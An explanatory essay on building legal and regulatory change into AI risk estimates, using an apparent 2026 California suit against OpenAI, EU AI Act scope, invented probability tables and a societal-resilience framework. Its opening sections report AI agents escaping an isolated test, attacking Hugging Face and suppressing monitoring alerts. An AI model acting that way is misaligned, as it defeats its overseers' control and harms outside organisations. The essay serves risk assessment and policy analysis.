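A court has yet to decide these accusations, but one of them matters for risk estimates whoever wins. The state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control over agents during testing but publicly disclosed 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both figures count the same kind of incident, a modeller who relied on public disclosures would have underestimated the incident rate by a factor of about three.

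The suit also shows how hard it can be to calculate compliance risk. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, and a court has to decide what counts as one violation. If the court counted each of the roughly 700 attacking agents, the total would be $3.5 million. If it counted 10 million misled users, a number invented for illustration, the total would be $50 billion. The state also wants the company to give up related profits and change its practices.

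The lawsuit could reduce or increase harm. A court order to monitor every test would probably make another escape less likely. But Boone reports that the complaint also uses OpenAI's own disclosures, such as its October report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. This may lead other developers to disclose less. The European Code tries to avoid this by recognising that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

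In Europe, the dispute is about whether the law covers internal tests at all. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market, and some lawyers argue that it therefore does not cover the tests, as The Next Web reported in October.

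There are good arguments on the other side. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents attacked a real company, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. The Code also commits signatories to assess risk throughout a model's life, including development before release. The exclusion should matter less for any model already on sale at the time of the tests. But a voluntary code can't extend the Act's scope, so the Commission or a court will have to settle the question.

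If the Code's deadlines applied, a developer would have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July and announced the incident the next day, so it could easily have met that deadline. It matters more whether European officials could have inspected the test environment in June.

### One estimate for each state of the law

An assessor can deal with this uncertainty by estimating the harm separately for each state that the law might be in, then weighting each estimate by its probability. Suppose that a new rule would require an independent inspector to approve the isolation of any environment for hacking tests. All the numbers here are invented:

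| State of the rule next year | Probability | Chance of a serious escape | Probability × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force and enforced | 0.5 | 1% | 0.5% |
| In force, but nobody inspects | 0.3 | 3% | 0.9% |
| Delayed | 0.2 | 4% | 0.8% |
| Total | 1 | | 2.2% |

An assessor who assumes the rule will work as written gets 1 percent, less than half the weighted figure, while one who assumes it will be late gets 4 percent, nearly twice the weighted figure. The separate rows are more useful than the total because a reader who disagrees about the politics can change the probabilities and keep the rest.

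A delay also affects every developer at once. If ten companies each face the risks in the table, the chance that at least two have an escape in the same year is about 2.4 percent. It would be 1.9 percent if each company's risk were 2.2 percent regardless of the law. The law is a shared cause of risk across the industry, as a rushed launch is across one company's safeguards, although the effect here is much smaller.

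The chances of an escape are hard to estimate. An assessor who compares companies before and after a rule takes effect may credit the rule with improvements that would have happened anyway. OpenAI, for example, had already tightened its monitoring by late August, before California sued. Comparing places with different laws has a similar weakness, because places with strict laws may also have more cautious companies. Experts would probably have to estimate the chances, and their ranges would be wide.

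Climate researchers offer a precedent for including the law in a risk calculation. Novelli and colleagues borrow a framework from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in which risk depends on the hazard, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and how people respond, including through new regulation. They use this framework to argue that the AI Act is too static because it sorts AI systems mainly by technology and field of use.

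### Putting the regulator on the map

Before estimating anything, an analyst can add public bodies to the control structure from an STPA analysis. For a hacking test in California in July 2026, the public part might look like this:

| Controller | What it can do | How it learns of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| State legislature | Pass laws and fund enforcement | Hearings, lobbying and news of accidents |
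| Office of Emergency Services | Collect reports, but not stop a test | Incident reports and quarterly risk summaries from developers |
| Attorney general | Issue subpoenas and sue | Complaints, whistleblowers and the press |

The map makes the gap in SB 53 easy to see. The office that collects incident reports had no guaranteed way to learn about an escape that injured nobody, and the body with the power to act relied on someone else to make the problem public. Arizona's officials were in a similar position, because they knew little about how Uber supervised its test drivers.

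Recording how long each step takes also helps. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. According to Xinhua, California served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, 71 days after the company's announcement, and sued nearly seven weeks after that. Officials working at this speed can't interrupt an attack, so an event tree for such an incident should have no branch in which the state stops it. The law can still make an attack less likely, through inspections and the fear of a lawsuit, and it can change what the company does afterwards.

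For a numerical estimate, the analyst could treat the regulator like any other safeguard and multiply the probability that officials learn of a weakness in time by the probability that they act on it. The 737 MAX is a good reason to estimate the two separately, because the planes kept flying after the first crash even though the FAA knew about the danger.

### Measuring how well a society can cope

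Governments also affect how much damage an attack does once it succeeds. A country with spare hospital beds and well-protected networks will suffer less from the same misuse of the same model. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose measuring this with indicators, as researchers already do for natural disasters. They group the indicators under three headings and give examples for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological attacks:

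| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, the conditions that expose a society to harm | Reliance on digital services, number of past attacks | Hospital beds per person, infant mortality, active extremist groups |
| Coping capacity, the means to respond straight away | Incident response teams, how quickly organisations install security updates | Emergency plans, stockpiles of medicine, trained first responders |
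| Adaptive capacity, longer-term measures | Training of security specialists, standards for critical infrastructure | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA, long-term health planning |

In the framework, law appears mostly under adaptive capacity, for example as security rules for power companies or mandatory DNA screening. The framework measures a country rather than a developer, so it complements an assessment of the developer.

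Gandhi and colleagues tried it on Australia using public data. Some indicators contradicted each other. An international index ranked the country's health system fifth for capacity, but Australia had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The conflict was sharper for cybersecurity. The International Telecommunication Union put Australia in its top tier, but only 15 percent of government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. This matters when assessing regulation because a country can have excellent rules that its own government doesn't follow.

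The trial gave Australia no overall score. Gandhi and colleagues couldn't judge whether the country was well prepared, because they had no standard for adequate resilience and no comparable data from other countries. They did identify specific improvements, such as screening DNA orders and building up medical stockpiles. They left out loss of control of AI because they thought its definitions were still too undeveloped for this kind of measurement.

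Individual indicators are easier to use in a risk calculation than a total score. Suppose criminals use an AI model to exploit a newly published software flaw. Within a month, 90 percent of organisations in one country have installed the fix, compared with only 60 percent in another. After that month, 10 in every 100 organisations are still vulnerable in the first country and 40 in the second, so the expected damage is four times as high in the second if everything else is equal. A developer could use such figures to decide where its model needs stricter safeguards, and a government could use them to estimate what a law on security updates would achieve.

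### Would forecasting politics make the estimate worse?

One objection to including political forecasts is that they are unreliable. Few people in early 2025 would have confidently predicted both that the EU would postpone its duties for high-risk AI systems and that OpenAI would ask for a stricter law. Adding such guesses to a calculation that already rests on uncertain expert judgement could make the result less stable without making it more accurate. It also gives assessors another way to reach the answer they want. A developer could assume strict enforcement to lower the risk estimate, or a campaigner could assume none to raise it.

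An assessment that leaves out the law still makes a forecast, because it treats today's rules and enforcement as 100 percent certain to continue. For the EU's duties on high-risk AI, even the enacted law turned out to be a bad prediction.

Often the assessor doesn't need a precise forecast anyway. Return to the rule on hacking tests, and suppose that the company's board will accept at most a 2.5 percent chance of a serious escape. If the other two outcomes keep their proportions, their average risk is 3.4 percent. With a probability *p* that officials enforce the rule, the overall risk is

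3.4% − 2.4% × p

This stays within the board's limit as long as *p*, the chance of enforcement, is at least 0.375. The board only needs to know whether *p* reaches that threshold, so a rough estimate can be enough. If nobody can tell whether it does, the company shouldn't count on the rule and can hire the inspector itself.

The objection is strongest when an assessment looks many years ahead, or when the risk estimates for different legal outcomes are nearly the same. If enforcement would only reduce the risk from 3 percent to 2.8 percent, modelling the politics isn't worth the effort. But for next year's risk from a test environment that nobody has inspected, a three-row table takes very little work.
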